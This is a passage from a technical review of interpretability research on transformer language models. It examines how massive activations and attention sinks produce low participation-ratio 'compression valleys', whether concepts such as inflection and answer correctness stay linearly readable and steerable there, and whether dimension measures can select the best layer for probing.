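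| Peak in the middle | Components needed to reconstruct MLP activations | 76% of 58 models | Kim |

The choice of tokens might explain why Llama 3 8B has a deep valley in one row and none in another. Llama's tokeniser, unlike GPT-2's, puts a start marker before every text by default, so a sample restricted to words would leave out Llama's largest vector but could still include GPT-2's. The reported activations are consistent with this explanation. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, the largest value is about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found very large activations at the start token in almost every layer of Llama 3 8B.

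### How one token can set the participation ratio

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these extreme values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Massive activations are often several orders of magnitude larger than the median. In Llama 2 7B, the researchers found at most four among the roughly 40,000 numbers that describe a short text at one layer.

A short calculation shows why so few numbers matter. Suppose one token has norm $M$, and let $T$ be the sum of the squared norms of all the other tokens. Without centring, the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the second-moment matrix add up to $M^2 + T$. The largest eigenvalue is at least as big as the sum of squared projections onto any one direction. Along the outlier's own direction, that sum is at least $M^2$. The squared eigenvalues therefore add up to at least $M^4$, and

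$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} \le \frac{(M^2 + T)^2}{M^4} = \left(1 + \frac{T}{M^2}\right)^2$$

With 999 tokens of norm 10 and one of norm 1,000, $T$ is 99,900 and $M^2$ is 1,000,000, so PR is at most about 1.21. This bound holds for any arrangement of the other tokens, whether they all point the same way, with a PR of 1 among themselves, or are spread evenly over a hundred directions, with a PR of 100.

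Other variance-based measures collapse too. In the same example, effective rank computed from eigenvalues cannot exceed about 2.5, and a single component accounts for 90% of the total. Centring doesn't help, because the mean of a thousand tokens contains only a thousandth of the outlier. If the other tokens average to zero, the participation ratio's upper bound is still about 1.21 after subtracting the mean.

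The outlier hardly changes the TwoNN estimate because it is almost equally far from its first and second neighbours, so it adds nearly nothing to the sum of logarithms. One such point among a thousand raises the estimated ID by about 0.1%. Cheng and colleagues also avoided the first token by using only the last token of each sequence. Their ID peak and a PR valley in the same layers can therefore come from different tokens as well as different measures.

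The depth of the valley also depends on the length of the text. If the first token is 30 times as long as each of the others, the bound is about 4.5 for a text of 1,000 tokens and 1.2 for one of 100. Chakraborty and colleagues used prompts of 20 to 150 tokens, so an outlier at the first token would have strongly affected their profiles.

### Attention sinks and the compression valley

Many attention heads in a transformer direct much of their attention to one token, called an attention sink, regardless of its content. The sink is usually the first token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that massive activations cause both attention sinks and compression valleys.

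The experiment used about 7,500 mathematics word problems and six models: Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B. The measurements at each layer were the norm of the first token, the entropy of the spectrum, and the sink rate, which is the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average. In most models, the first token's norm jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 at a layer between 0 and 5. At the same layer, entropy fell and the sink rate rose towards 1. The layer was fixed for each model, and code, web text and other mathematics problems gave similar results. In Pythia, all three changes appeared within about the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

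The researchers correlated the changes from one layer to the next, to guard against a misleading correlation caused by a shared trend with depth. Changes in norm and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. Changes in norm and in the next layer's sink rate had a weaker correlation of 0.58.

Their theorem is a stronger version of the bound above. If $\alpha$ is the average squared cosine between the outlier and the other tokens, weighted by those tokens' squared norms, then

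$$p_1 \ge \frac{M^2 + \alpha T}{M^2 + T}$$

PR is at most 1 divided by the square of this fraction, and entropy has a matching upper limit. These limits were loose in the early layers of Pythia 410M but nearly exact in the valley. There, $\alpha T$ was small next to $M^2$, so the length of one token's vector accounted for almost the whole effect.

Experiments on the models support the same mechanism. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted what the MLP in layer 0 of Llama 3 8B adds to the first token. That token's norm then stayed within twice that of the other tokens, entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the sink rate fell from at least 0.85 to zero. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the outlier builds up in more than one stage, and the valley disappeared only when they removed every stage. The link to sinks is less reliable, since sinks persisted in some models after the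 valley disappeared.

It is hard to judge how much the entropy recovers, because the paper plots normalised entropy but quotes values in bits. A value of 0.45 would mean an effective rank of 1.4 if it is in bits, but about 11 if it is a fraction of the maximum for a 200-token prompt.

The researchers propose three stages of processing based on these results. In roughly the first 20% of layers, attention is diffuse and mixes information between tokens. From 20% to 85%, the massive activation is present, many heads attend to the sink and so add almost nothing, and entropy is low. In the last 15%, the ordinary tokens' norms grow to match the first token's, and attention moves to specific nearby positions.

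The third stage explains the late expansion in many profiles. The ratio of norms falls from above 1,000 to below 10. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 10 allows a PR of up to about 121. The norms of ordinary tokens start to grow at 40% to 60% of the depth, so the expansion cannot come only from software that returns the last layer after its final normalisation.

The boundaries between stages are approximate, and the first stage lasts only one layer in some models. Gemma 7B reaches the same imbalance differently. All its tokens start with large norms, which then shrink for every token except the first.

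Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the middle layers keep high-level context in a few dominant directions and discard redundant detail. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because its bound holds whatever the content tokens do. A valley is therefore not evidence that the information in those tokens has been compressed. The next section discusses their finding that linear probes do well in these layers.

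### The layer where the outlier appears

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to one early layer in each of ten models. It is layer 2 in Mistral 7B, Phi-3-mini and a DeepSeek model; layer 4 or 5 in Qwen2.5; layer 6 or 7 in Llama 3.1 8B; and layer 7 in Qwen3.

In Qwen3-4B, the jump happens at layer 7 in two steps. The normalisation before the MLP multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and the first token is unusually strong in the coordinates with the largest factors, so it enters the MLP with a much larger norm than the other tokens. The MLP then amplifies it further, and the residual stream carries the result through the later layers. The resulting vector points in nearly the same direction for every text. The jump also occurred at the same layer for inputs of 10 to more than 1,000 tokens and for tasks from arithmetic to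 open-ended writing.

The claim that very large activations come from a single layer is somewhat too strong. When Shi and colleagues removed the MLP in that layer, a large activation still emerged but then faded with depth. In Llama 3.1 and Mistral, the norm keeps growing after the layer they identify. The disagreement with the multi-stage account may therefore arise partly because some researchers look for the steepest jump and others look for every layer that contributes.

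Because the outlier originates early, the sharp drop into the valley of a PR profile marks the point where the model writes a nearly constant vector into one token, and the other tokens need not change there. This could also explain the early peak that Chakraborty and colleagues found in Qwen. If the dimension of the content tokens rose steadily through layers 1 to 10 and the outlier appeared at layer 4, PR over all tokens would peak just before layer 4. Llama 3 8B has its outlier in almost every layer, so few layers remain where such a peak could form. Recomputing the profile without the outlier tokens would test this explanation.

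### What remains without the outlier

The valley can mislead someone studying content tokens and also serve a useful function in the model. The simplest test of whether it misleads is to leave out the first token and measure the participation ratio again.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) report that, with all tokens included, the top principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance at the middle layer of ten models, so the participation ratio was at most about 2 in each. They computed these shares after subtracting the mean, which confirms that centring does not remove the problem.

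Dropping the first position lowered the top component's share in Llama 3.1 8B from 97% to 3%. If no other direction then held more than 3%, PR rose from at most 1.06 to at least 33. GPT-2 also lost its dominant direction. But the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B, and one direction remained dominant in Pythia, probably because these two models also have massive activations at later tokens, such as delimiters. Researchers studying such models have to either find and exclude every outlier token or remove the dominant direction itself.

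Delisle and Tan did the latter while studying sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation vector from a small number of learned directions. Their autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the top component. Across the models they tested, autoencoders that used 64 directions per token missed 12% to 33% of this remaining variance, and the top 64 principal components missed more. Capturing 90% of it would therefore take more than 60 components in these layers, where PR over all tokens is at most 2.

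These comparisons come mainly from the middle layer. They show that removing the outliers can greatly raise PR where it is lowest, but they don't show at which layer PR would then peak. The ablation by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues covers every layer, but deleting an MLP's output changes what the model computes afterwards, whereas dropping a token from the measurement does not.

A profile computed from one chosen token per text is less affected by very large activations, provided they don't occur at that token. In Llama 3.1, a single coordinate holds 32% of the residual stream's variance. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports a PR of 10.2 at the token where the model commits to a decision, or 14.2 after rescaling every coordinate to unit variance. A PR of 10.2 means no direction holds more than about 31% of the variance at that token.

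Even at the last token, massive activations can add a large amount of variance if some texts end in a delimiter that has one and others end in an ordinary word. Subtracting the mean removes the outlier only when every text has the same one.

### Whether the model needs the large activations

Shi and colleagues tested how much Qwen3-4B relies on the outlier token by setting some of the token's coordinates to zero at the input to attention, in the layers after the outlier appears. Zeroing the coordinates with the largest activations cut accuracy on a four-choice science test from 86.7% to 29.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Zeroing random coordinates also badly hurt performance. But zeroing the 10% of coordinates with the largest normalisation factors raised the average over five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9.

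Zeroing all of the token's coordinates reduced accuracy on MMLU from 53.8% to 27.7%. A model fine-tuned with the same coordinates set to zero reached 52.4%. The trained model therefore depends on this token, but it can learn to do almost as well without it.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether models produce massive activations only because the residual stream has to serve too many purposes. The models tested, with 160 million and 290 million parameters, had a separate, protected channel for the answer. The start-token outlier reappeared inside that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the outlier larger. This supports the view that massive activations have a function, though the evidence comes only from small models.

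The most common explanation of that function is that heads with nothing useful to add can attend to the sink and leave the other tokens nearly unchanged. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that this also keeps tokens from mixing so much that they all become alike. Neither benefit requires the content tokens to occupy fewer directions. Attention and the MLP also work on a normalised copy of the residual stream, in which the first token's vector is no longer hundreds of times longer than the others. A low PR could therefore be a by-product of a useful mechanism.

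### The profile inside the feed-forward layers

Kim measured activations that are less exposed to this effect. An MLP (feed-forward network) expands each token's vector into a wider one, then projects it back to the width of the residual stream. Kim recorded the wide vectors just before that projection, for about 100,000 tokens per layer. For each layer, he computed the principal components and counted how many it takes to rebuild the vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to the originals.

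This method limits the influence of outliers. Cosine similarity ignores length, so each token counts equally, and first tokens made up only about 0.05% of the sample. Each wide vector also belongs to a single layer, so although a massive activation persists across layers in the residual stream, inside the MLPs it should dominate only the layers that write or cancel it.

In 76% of the 58 models, the middle third of the layers had a higher average count than either the first or the last third. On Qwen3-8B, the profiles from five English datasets and one Chinese dataset all correlated with one another at 0.94 or higher. A Qwen2.5-3B network with random weights had no middle peak, so training produces the shape. The MLPs' outputs, which are added to the residual stream, also had a middle peak in all six models that Kim checked.

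A single direction still accounted for more than 90% of the variance in a few layers (layer 2 of Qwen2.5-3B and layers 10 and 11 of Gemma-3-4B). The two ways of counting components disagree sharply in these layers. Under the cosine rule, layers 10 and 11 of Gemma each needed more than 8,000 of 10,240 components. A rule based on a share of the variance, set to give the same total over all layers, gave them 2,176 and 128 respectively. The variance rule therefore produced a dip in dimension in the middle of the network, where the cosine rule gave a high dimension.

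Kim then used the counts to set layer widths in smaller models trained to imitate the originals. On Gemma-3-4B, widths from the cosine rule gave an average benchmark score of 54.2, equal widths gave 53.4 and widths from the variance rule gave 52.6. These results suggest that the low-variance directions in those two layers matter to the model, though each comes from a single training run. On Qwen2.5-3B, where the dominated layer is near the input, the two rules did equally well.

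The middle peak still cannot replace a PR profile of the residual stream, because the threshold is so strict that the count includes thousands of directions with little variance, which barely affect PR. The count's profile also differs from the ID profile. Many of the models whose count has no clear middle peak are small or belong to the OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, yet Cheng and colleagues found ID peaks in Llama 3 and Mistral.

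## Concepts that stay readable where dimension is low

In the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, a single principal component can account for 90% of the variance. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, also the source of the previous section's component counts, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani found that a linear probe can still tell past-tense verbs from plural nouns in these layers with few errors. This is the most direct counterexample to the idea that low-dimensional layers are hard to read.

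### Word identity and inflection

Li and Subramani probed 25 models for each word's lemma (the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share) and its inflection (such as past tense, plural or superlative). Their English data contain 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives with 7,848 lemmas and eight inflections. The most common inflection, the singular, covers 36% of the words. The linear probe was a ridge regression on the residual stream at each word's last token.

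The table gives values for the first, middle and last layers. The values collapse in the middle for the top three models but not for the bottom three.

| Model | Components for 90% of variance | Inflection accuracy (%) | Lemma accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 838 / 1 / 914 | 92.9 / 97.3 / 91.5 | 90.6 / 73.7 / 60.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,952 / 1 / 1,925 | 94.2 / 97.4 / 95.3 | 98.0 / 86.5 / 77.2 |
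| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 835 / 1 / 452 | 91.3 / 95.9 / 93.0 | 84.5 / 61.0 / 59.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1,772 / 2,279 / 1,550 | 89.7 / 95.9 / 96.5 | 83.2 / 75.5 / 76.3 |
| BERT Base | 461 / 451 / 446 | 93.4 / 97.7 / 95.1 | 85.8 / 66.5 / 50.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3 Large | 688 / 635 / 423 | 93.9 / 97.2 / 95.5 | 91.4 / 67.3 / 30.9 |

In all three models with a collapse, the probe read inflection more accurately in the middle layer than at either end of the network, where explaining 90% of the variance takes hundreds of components. Across all models and the five depths, English accuracy stayed between 89.7% and 98.2%. Accuracy varied more between languages, but the collapse lowered it little in any of them. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the middle layer's accuracy was within about two points of the best of the five depths in each of six languages, although it was only 84.7% in Turkish.

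The lemma becomes harder to read with depth, but the collapse doesn't appear to be the cause. Excluding instruction-tuned versions, the paper gives component counts and accuracies for five models with a collapse and six without. From the first layer to the middle one, linear accuracy fell by an average of 17 points in the models with a collapse and 16 in those without. The steepest fall over the whole network was in DeBERTa-v3 Large, which has no collapse. In GPT-2 XL, dimension recovers by the last layer, but lemma accuracy keeps falling.

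Information about the lemma also remains when a linear probe can no longer recover it. In the middle of Qwen2.5 1.5B, an MLP probe recovered 90.1% of lemmas, while the linear probe recovered 61.0%.

Inflection is an easy concept to read because a word's ending often shows it. Accuracy this close to its ceiling can show that the collapse does little harm, but not much about which layer is best. Errors on rare forms could also go unnoticed. Superlatives make up 0.5% of the English words, so a probe could misread every one in the collapsed layers and lose only half a percentage point of overall accuracy.

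A few outlier tokens can cause the collapse, so the result is strong evidence against judging readability by a component count or PR computed over all words, but weaker evidence against using the same measures without the outliers.

### Selectivity scores

Li and Subramani also measured selectivity, giving each word a random label as Hewitt and Liang did. For inflection, it was highest in the later layers in some models and in the middle in others:

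| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.289 | 0.549 | 0.553 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.017 | 0.416 | 0.484 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.199 | 0.589 | 0.548 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.128 | 0.538 | 0.528 |
| BERT Base | 0.348 | 0.556 | 0.609 |
| DeBERTa-v3 Large | 0.279 | 0.545 | 0.681 |

Selectivity rises by the middle layer whether or not dimension collapses, mostly because accuracy on the random labels falls. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy on the random labels fell from 71.4% to 37.0% between the first and middle layers as word identity became harder to read, while accuracy on the real labels rose by less than 5 points. So the higher selectivity in the collapsed layers isn't evidence that inflection became much easier to read there.

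Linear selectivity for the lemma never exceeded 0.184 in English and was close to zero in the first layers of several models. Li and Subramani conclude that the probes recover lemmas by memorising individual words, which is unsurprising for a task with thousands of classes.

### Steering in the collapsed layers

The same study tested whether adding a vector to a word's activation could change its inflection. For inflection $i$, the steering vector was

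$$s_i = \mu_i - \frac{\lambda}{|C|-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\mu_j$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average activation of words with that inflection, $C$ is the set of inflections and $\lambda$ ranged from 1 to 100. The researchers added the vector to the activations of 1,000 test words and checked whether the linear probe changed its prediction.

According to the abstract of the July 2026 version of *Model Internal Sleuthing*, steering works less well in strongly compressed middle layers, even though probe accuracy remains high. The paper's accounts of this result conflict. In one passage, the effect in the Qwen2.5 models drops from 1.0 to between 0.6 and 0.7. In the detailed results, however, steering changed the prediction 98% to 100% of the time at every depth in most models, and the only named exception is DeBERTa-v3 Large, whose dimension does not collapse. According to a third passage, low dimension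 should make steering more effective. The link between collapse and weak steering is therefore best treated as unconfirmed.

The test is also weak evidence of control over the model, because the probe measures success. Adding the same vector changes a linear probe's scores by the same amount for every word, so success mostly reflects how far apart the class averages already are along the probe's weights. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the vector also contains a negative multiple of the average that all the inflections share, which isn't specific to any of them.

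Normalisation cannot explain the result, because the probe in this experiment read the steered activations directly, with no later layer in between. Where later layers are involved, they normalise each token's vector, so very large activations could weaken steering in Qwen2.5. Activations reach about 8,000 in the 1.5B model. Adding a vector of length 20 to a token with an entry that large turns the token's vector by at most about 0.14 degrees, compared with about 11 degrees for a token of length 100.

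Outlier tokens are also too rare to explain it just by resisting the added vector. They occur mostly at the start of a text or at delimiters, and the test used only words. The English data have 8,415 sentences, so at most 15% of the words come first in their sentence. If steering failed on all of these, the effect would still be about 0.85. Outliers could do more damage by distorting the class averages used to build the vectors. However, GPT-2 and Pythia also collapse to one component, and the paper singles out only Qwen2.5.

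The location of the reported drop in steering is another problem. Li and Subramani place it around 10% of the way through the network, but the collapse in dimension extends through the middle layers. If low dimension itself weakened steering, steering should stay weak throughout the collapse.

### Readability as a guide to control

Other experiments show more clearly that a readable layer may be a poor place to steer. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compares three omni-modal architectures, which handle several kinds of input such as text and audio. The best layer for probing ranged from 29% of the way through the network to the end, while the best layer for steering was always between 48% and 74%. The paper suggests that steering needs a layer where the concept is already readable and enough later layers for the change to take effect, but these two conditions did not fully predict the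 results.

In speech models, the correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering depends on the model and the concept. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.004 for the speaker's sex or gender in Whisper, where probing worked best at layer index 9 and steering at 23. For the speaker's age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers for probing and steering were adjacent.

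A steered change can also fade before it reaches the output. *Stories in Space* (2026) chose a layer where linear probes were close to their best for every domain, but steering with the probe weights at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour. Probes at later layers showed that the effect disappeared within a few layers. Steering a range of layers made the effect last to the output.

A direction can also steer a model even when it separates examples of a concept poorly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the difference between class averages in Gemma separated truthful from untruthful examples with an AUROC of only 0.596, where chance is 0.5, but steering along that direction still changed the model's behaviour. Anyone who wants to control a model therefore has to test how steering at each candidate layer changes its output. A high probe score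 can help narrow the search, but it doesn't settle which layer to use.

### Why a concept can survive a collapse

A linear probe for a concept with two classes uses one direction, and a probe for eight inflections uses at most seven. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so a concept needs only a small fraction of them.

The directions a concept needs can also have little variance, as the stretching argument in the theory section showed. Suppose one coordinate has a value of 8,000 for 5% of words and zero for the rest, which are sizes like those in Qwen2.5. Its variance is about 3 million. If the activations also vary along 1,000 other directions with a variance of 1 in each, the outlier coordinate holds 99.97% of the total variance and PR is about 1.001. Inflection could lie in any seven of the other directions and still be readable.

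Li and Subramani's results show that inflection stays readable where dimension is low, but not how many directions it uses or how much variance lies along them. Two studies from 2026 are relevant to those questions.

### Correctness in two to eight dimensions

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined whether an answer's correctness can be read from a model's activations, using 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. They ran each question-answer pair through the model and kept the last token's vector.

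They counted the useful dimensions with partial least squares, which finds the direction along which the activations have the greatest covariance with the labels, then adds further directions one at a time. They trained a probe on the first $k$ directions and varied $k$ from 1 to 32. In every model, the probe did best with between two and eight directions and got worse with more. In GPT-2, its AUROC was 0.76 with three directions and 0.62 with 32.

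The decline reflects the shortage of labels discussed in the theory section, not a loss of signal from the extra directions. With too few labels, a probe fits noise in uninformative directions, so the peak depends partly on the size of the dataset.

The best boundary that Cho and colleagues found was a flat one between the averages of the correct and incorrect answers. A flat boundary depends on a single direction, whatever the dimension of the subspace it lies in. The additional components help the probe find that direction, so the concept itself doesn't necessarily take two to eight dimensions.

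The researchers ran several controls:

- They kept all the answers to a question on the same side of the split between training and test data, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the question.
- They repeated the test without partial least squares, using the difference between the two class averages in the full residual stream. This gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91, and the supervised subspace added an average of 0.057. The signal is therefore not a product of the method.
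- They tried features that use no labels, which reached only 0.51 to 0.62. Among these was the local intrinsic dimension around each answer, at 0.51 to 0.58.
- They represented each class by two or three averages instead of one. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.4 points, which suggests that each class forms a single cluster.

The poor result for local intrinsic dimension shows that the dimension near an answer hardly indicates whether that answer is correct. It is only indirect evidence about whether a layer's overall dimension indicates how well a probe will do there, because it doesn't test that.

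Cho and colleagues then intervened on the activations. Steering along the correctness direction changed the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points in Qwen2 7B. Removing the subspace reduced detection to chance. To find how many directions the effect requires, they learned a rotation of the activations and swapped a few of the rotated coordinates between correct and incorrect answers. Swapping five or fewer reversed the predicted correctness.

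The best layers for reading correctness fit the counterexample from inflection. In Qwen2 7B, Cho and colleagues' best correctness probe was at layer 20 of 28, about 71% of the depth, with an AUROC of 0.94. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a compression valley in the same model, and the valleys they found usually extend from about 20% to 85% of the depth. Correctness therefore seems to be most readable where dimension over all tokens is very low. But Cho and colleagues probed only the last token, whose dimension could be much higher.

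### Concept directions and high-variance directions

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether concepts lie along high- or low-variance directions. They took 27 concepts from sets of word pairs, such as male and female, country and capital, or a verb and its past tense. In each of 17 models, they computed one direction per concept by averaging the differences between the paired words' final-layer activations.

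This study measures variance in the model's output matrix, not in its activations. The researchers ranked the matrix's principal directions from largest variance to smallest and measured how much of a concept's direction lies along each one. They then went down the ranking until the directions accounted for half of the concept's squared length, and recorded what share of the total variance those directions held.

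The figure was 92.6% for an average concept and 75.8% for a random direction, which is spread evenly over the ranking and so reaches the halfway point after half of the principal directions. The concepts therefore lie further towards the low-variance end than random directions do. This held in 14 of the 17 models. The two smallest Llama models showed practically no difference, and OLMoE showed the opposite pattern.

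Subtracting paired words could create this result artificially, because it cancels whatever the two words share, which may be a lot along the high-variance directions. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the test on directions found without subtraction, using sparse autoencoder features and linear probe weights. They report that a second score, which is negative when a direction avoids high variance, was clearly negative for both.

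Random directions also get negative scores, though, so zero is the wrong baseline for that score. In Qwen2.5 3B, random directions scored −0.175, the subtraction method −0.272 and the probes −0.185, so the probes give little independent support in that model. Random directions ranged from −0.161 to −0.207 across the nine Qwen models. The autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.193, which is weak evidence without a baseline from the same model. The features in Gemma 2 2B scored −0.240, and nearly all of their plotted curves lie below the random range. Overall, the evidence is strongest for the subtraction method, which is also the most likely to exaggerate the effect.

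A separate test gives firmer evidence that low-variance directions carry readable information. The researchers trained linear probes for 13 parts of speech on the tenth of directions with the highest variance and on the tenth with the lowest. Accuracy was 55% to 64% in the top tenth and 51% to 63% in the bottom tenth. Probes on the top tenth were slightly more accurate in six of the eight models, and probes on the bottom tenth were more accurate in the other two, both Qwen2.5 models. Probes using every direction reached 78% to 86%, so neither tenth contains all the information.

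Steering experiments suggest a possible advantage in keeping concepts out of the high-variance directions. Acharya and colleagues split each concept vector into a high-variance part and a low-variance part, then added each part to the model at four layers. They measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text less well. In Gemma 2 2B, at one steering strength, the high-variance part raised perplexity by 4.8% and the low-variance part by 1.8%. Two Llama models showed the same pattern, but Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B did not.

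This evidence shows that a probe can get useful information from directions that add almost nothing to a variance-weighted count of dimensions. It can't show that concepts avoid the particular direction that dominates a compression valley, because none of it measures the spectrum of activations at each layer.

### One concept and many concepts

One could accept all of these results and still argue that dimension is linked to readability. Each concept may need only one direction, but a layer from which probes can read hundreds of concepts may need hundreds. A peak in dimension would then mark the layer with the most readable concepts, even if it isn't the best layer for reading any particular one.

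Part of this is correct. Suppose $k$ yes-or-no concepts can occur in every combination, which gives $2^k$ kinds of text. To read them all without error, the $k$ flat boundaries have to divide the space into $2^k$ regions. In $n$ dimensions they can produce at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{k}{i}$$

regions, which is less than $2^k$ whenever $n$ is smaller than $k$. Ten boundaries in nine dimensions, for example, make at most 1,023 of the 1,024 regions required. Ten independent concepts therefore need at least ten dimensions.

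But this limits the number of directions with any variance at all. If the concepts have equal variance and nothing else varies, PR equals $k$. If one outlier direction dominates, PR can be close to 1 while every concept remains readable, as in the example with 1,000 ordinary directions. Activations with a PR of 2 can therefore vary along thousands of directions. A PR of 50 does guarantee that they vary along at least 50, although those directions need not correspond to anything a person would label.

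The limit also doesn't apply when only a few concepts appear in any one text, because most combinations then never occur. This allows superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. Acharya and colleagues suggest that grammar may occupy the high-variance directions, leaving other concepts to share the rest. If so, total dimension would be a poor estimate of the space available for concepts. This is their interpretation, and they did not measure how many concepts share the space.

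Lemma accuracy is a rough test of the defender's reply. Distinguishing thousands of lemmas should use far more directions than distinguishing eight inflections, so a real loss of dimension should lower lemma accuracy more than inflection accuracy. Yet lemma accuracy fell by nearly the same amount on average in models with and without a collapse. The test is limited because it covers only 11 models that differ in many other ways, and because a lemma is one property with many values rather than many independent concepts.

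The correctness study makes concepts harder to count, because correctness can count as one concept or several depending on whether a researcher looks for a direction that works on one dataset or on all of them. Probes trained on one question-answering dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on others, but training on several datasets together raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

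None of these three studies counted the concepts readable at each layer and compared the count with PR. Li and Subramani come closest, but they tested only two properties and counted principal components instead of using PR. Acharya and colleagues studied 27 concepts but took their probe directions only from the final layer, and Cho and colleagues studied only one concept.

A direct test would be to train probes for several hundred concepts at every layer and count how many exceed a fixed accuracy on held-out data. Researchers would also need to check how much the concepts overlap, since a hundred labels that all follow from a text's topic might use only a few directions. They could then compare the count with PR, computed on the same tokens with and without the outliers, and see whether the two still correlate after removing their shared trend with depth.

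## Can dimension pick the best layer without labels?

Someone who wants to read one concept only needs to know which layer to probe, not how many other concepts each layer holds. So a practical test of the claim about dimension is to compute a measure of dimension at every layer from unlabelled texts, choose the layer where it is highest, and see how well a probe does there. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) ran this test on encoders in *Reading Between the Layers*. Probes at the layer with the highest PR did slightly worse on average than probes at the last layer.

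### Scoring a choice of layer

Let $M(l)$ be a probe's score at layer $l$ on held-out data, $L$ the last layer and $\hat{l}$ the chosen one. Batra and colleagues use two scores for the size of the benefit:

$$\text{gain} = M(\hat{l}) - M(L), \qquad \text{gap} = \max_j M(j) - M(\hat{l})$$

The gain is how much more accurate a probe is at the chosen layer than at the last layer, where researchers commonly probe. The gap is how much accuracy they lose by using the chosen layer instead of training a probe at every layer and picking the best. If accuracy is 80% at the last layer, 84% at the best one and 83% at the chosen one, the gain is 3 points and the gap is 1 point.

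They also report how often the chosen layer is the best one and how often it is among the best three. In a 12-layer model, a random choice would be the best layer 8% of the time and among the best three 25% of the time. These rates don't measure how much worse a wrong choice is than the best layer, so a rule can score well on them and still lose accuracy on average.

The gap is usually an overestimate, because the researcher picks the best layer from noisy scores. If twelve layers are equally good and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will exceed the average by about 1.6 points. Real errors are less independent, since every layer's probe is tested on the same texts, so the overestimate should be smaller.

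### From comparing models to comparing layers

Researchers first used dimension this way to compare models. In 2023, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues introduced RankMe, the effective rank of a model's output vectors, calculated from their singular values. They found that image models trained without labels tended to do better on labelled tasks when their RankMe was high.

In *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank*, Aldeneh, Thilak and colleagues (2024) tested RankMe on both models and layers. They trained nine versions of HuBERT, a speech model, and saved each one every 20,000 steps. At layers 0, 3, 6 and 9, they compared effective rank with performance on four tasks: phoneme recognition on two datasets, keyword spotting and speaker identification.

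Within a single layer, versions with higher rank did better. Kendall's correlation, which compares how two measures order the same items, ranged from 0.34 to 0.75. Part of this agreement probably comes from training time, because rank rose throughout training and longer-trained models tend to perform better.

Effective rank could not identify the best layer. After about 10,000 steps, the average effective rank was 158 at layer 0, 229 at layer 3, 261 at layer 6 and 290 at layer 9. But layer 6 was best for phonemes, layers 3 and 6 for keywords, and layer 3 for identifying speakers. Choosing the layer with the highest average would have selected layer 9, which was best for none of these tasks.

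The two results are compatible. The same layer in two versions of a model probably holds similar kinds of information, so a higher rank may mean that more of it is available. But different layers hold different kinds of information, and rank doesn't show which kind a task needs.

### Choosing by one measure

Batra and colleagues tested 12 encoders on eight datasets. The tasks were to classify single texts, classify the relation between two sentences, and rate how similar two sentences are. They combined the token vectors in up to four ways and trained a linear probe and a small MLP at every layer, which gave 383 evaluations. They scored the classification tasks by accuracy and the similarity tasks by Spearman correlation multiplied by 100.

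The study computed each measure on a 10% sample of the same combined vectors that the probes used. This avoids a weakness of several studies in earlier sections, which measured dimension on one set of points and readability on another.

| Layer chosen by | Gain over last layer (points) | Gap to best layer (points) | Best layer found | Among best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 1.20 | 1.80 | 28.5% | 51.7% |
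| Highest effective rank (RankMe) | 0.45 | 2.55 | 23.8% | 42.8% |
| Always the last layer | 0 | 3.00 | 23.5% | 38.9% |
| Highest entropy | −0.29 | 3.28 | 19.8% | 39.7% |
| Highest participation ratio | −0.71 | 3.71 | 22.2% | 40.7% |
| Highest stable rank | −0.73 | 3.72 | 21.7% | 40.2% |
| Highest intrinsic dimension (TwoNN) | −0.90 | 3.89 | 15.4% | 34.7% |

The layer with the highest PR was the best one in 85 of the 383 evaluations, against 90 for the last layer. It was among the best three in 156, against 149. These differences are small enough to be chance. The average loss of 0.71 points means that when the highest PR was at the wrong layer, choosing that layer tended to lower the score more than using the last layer would have.

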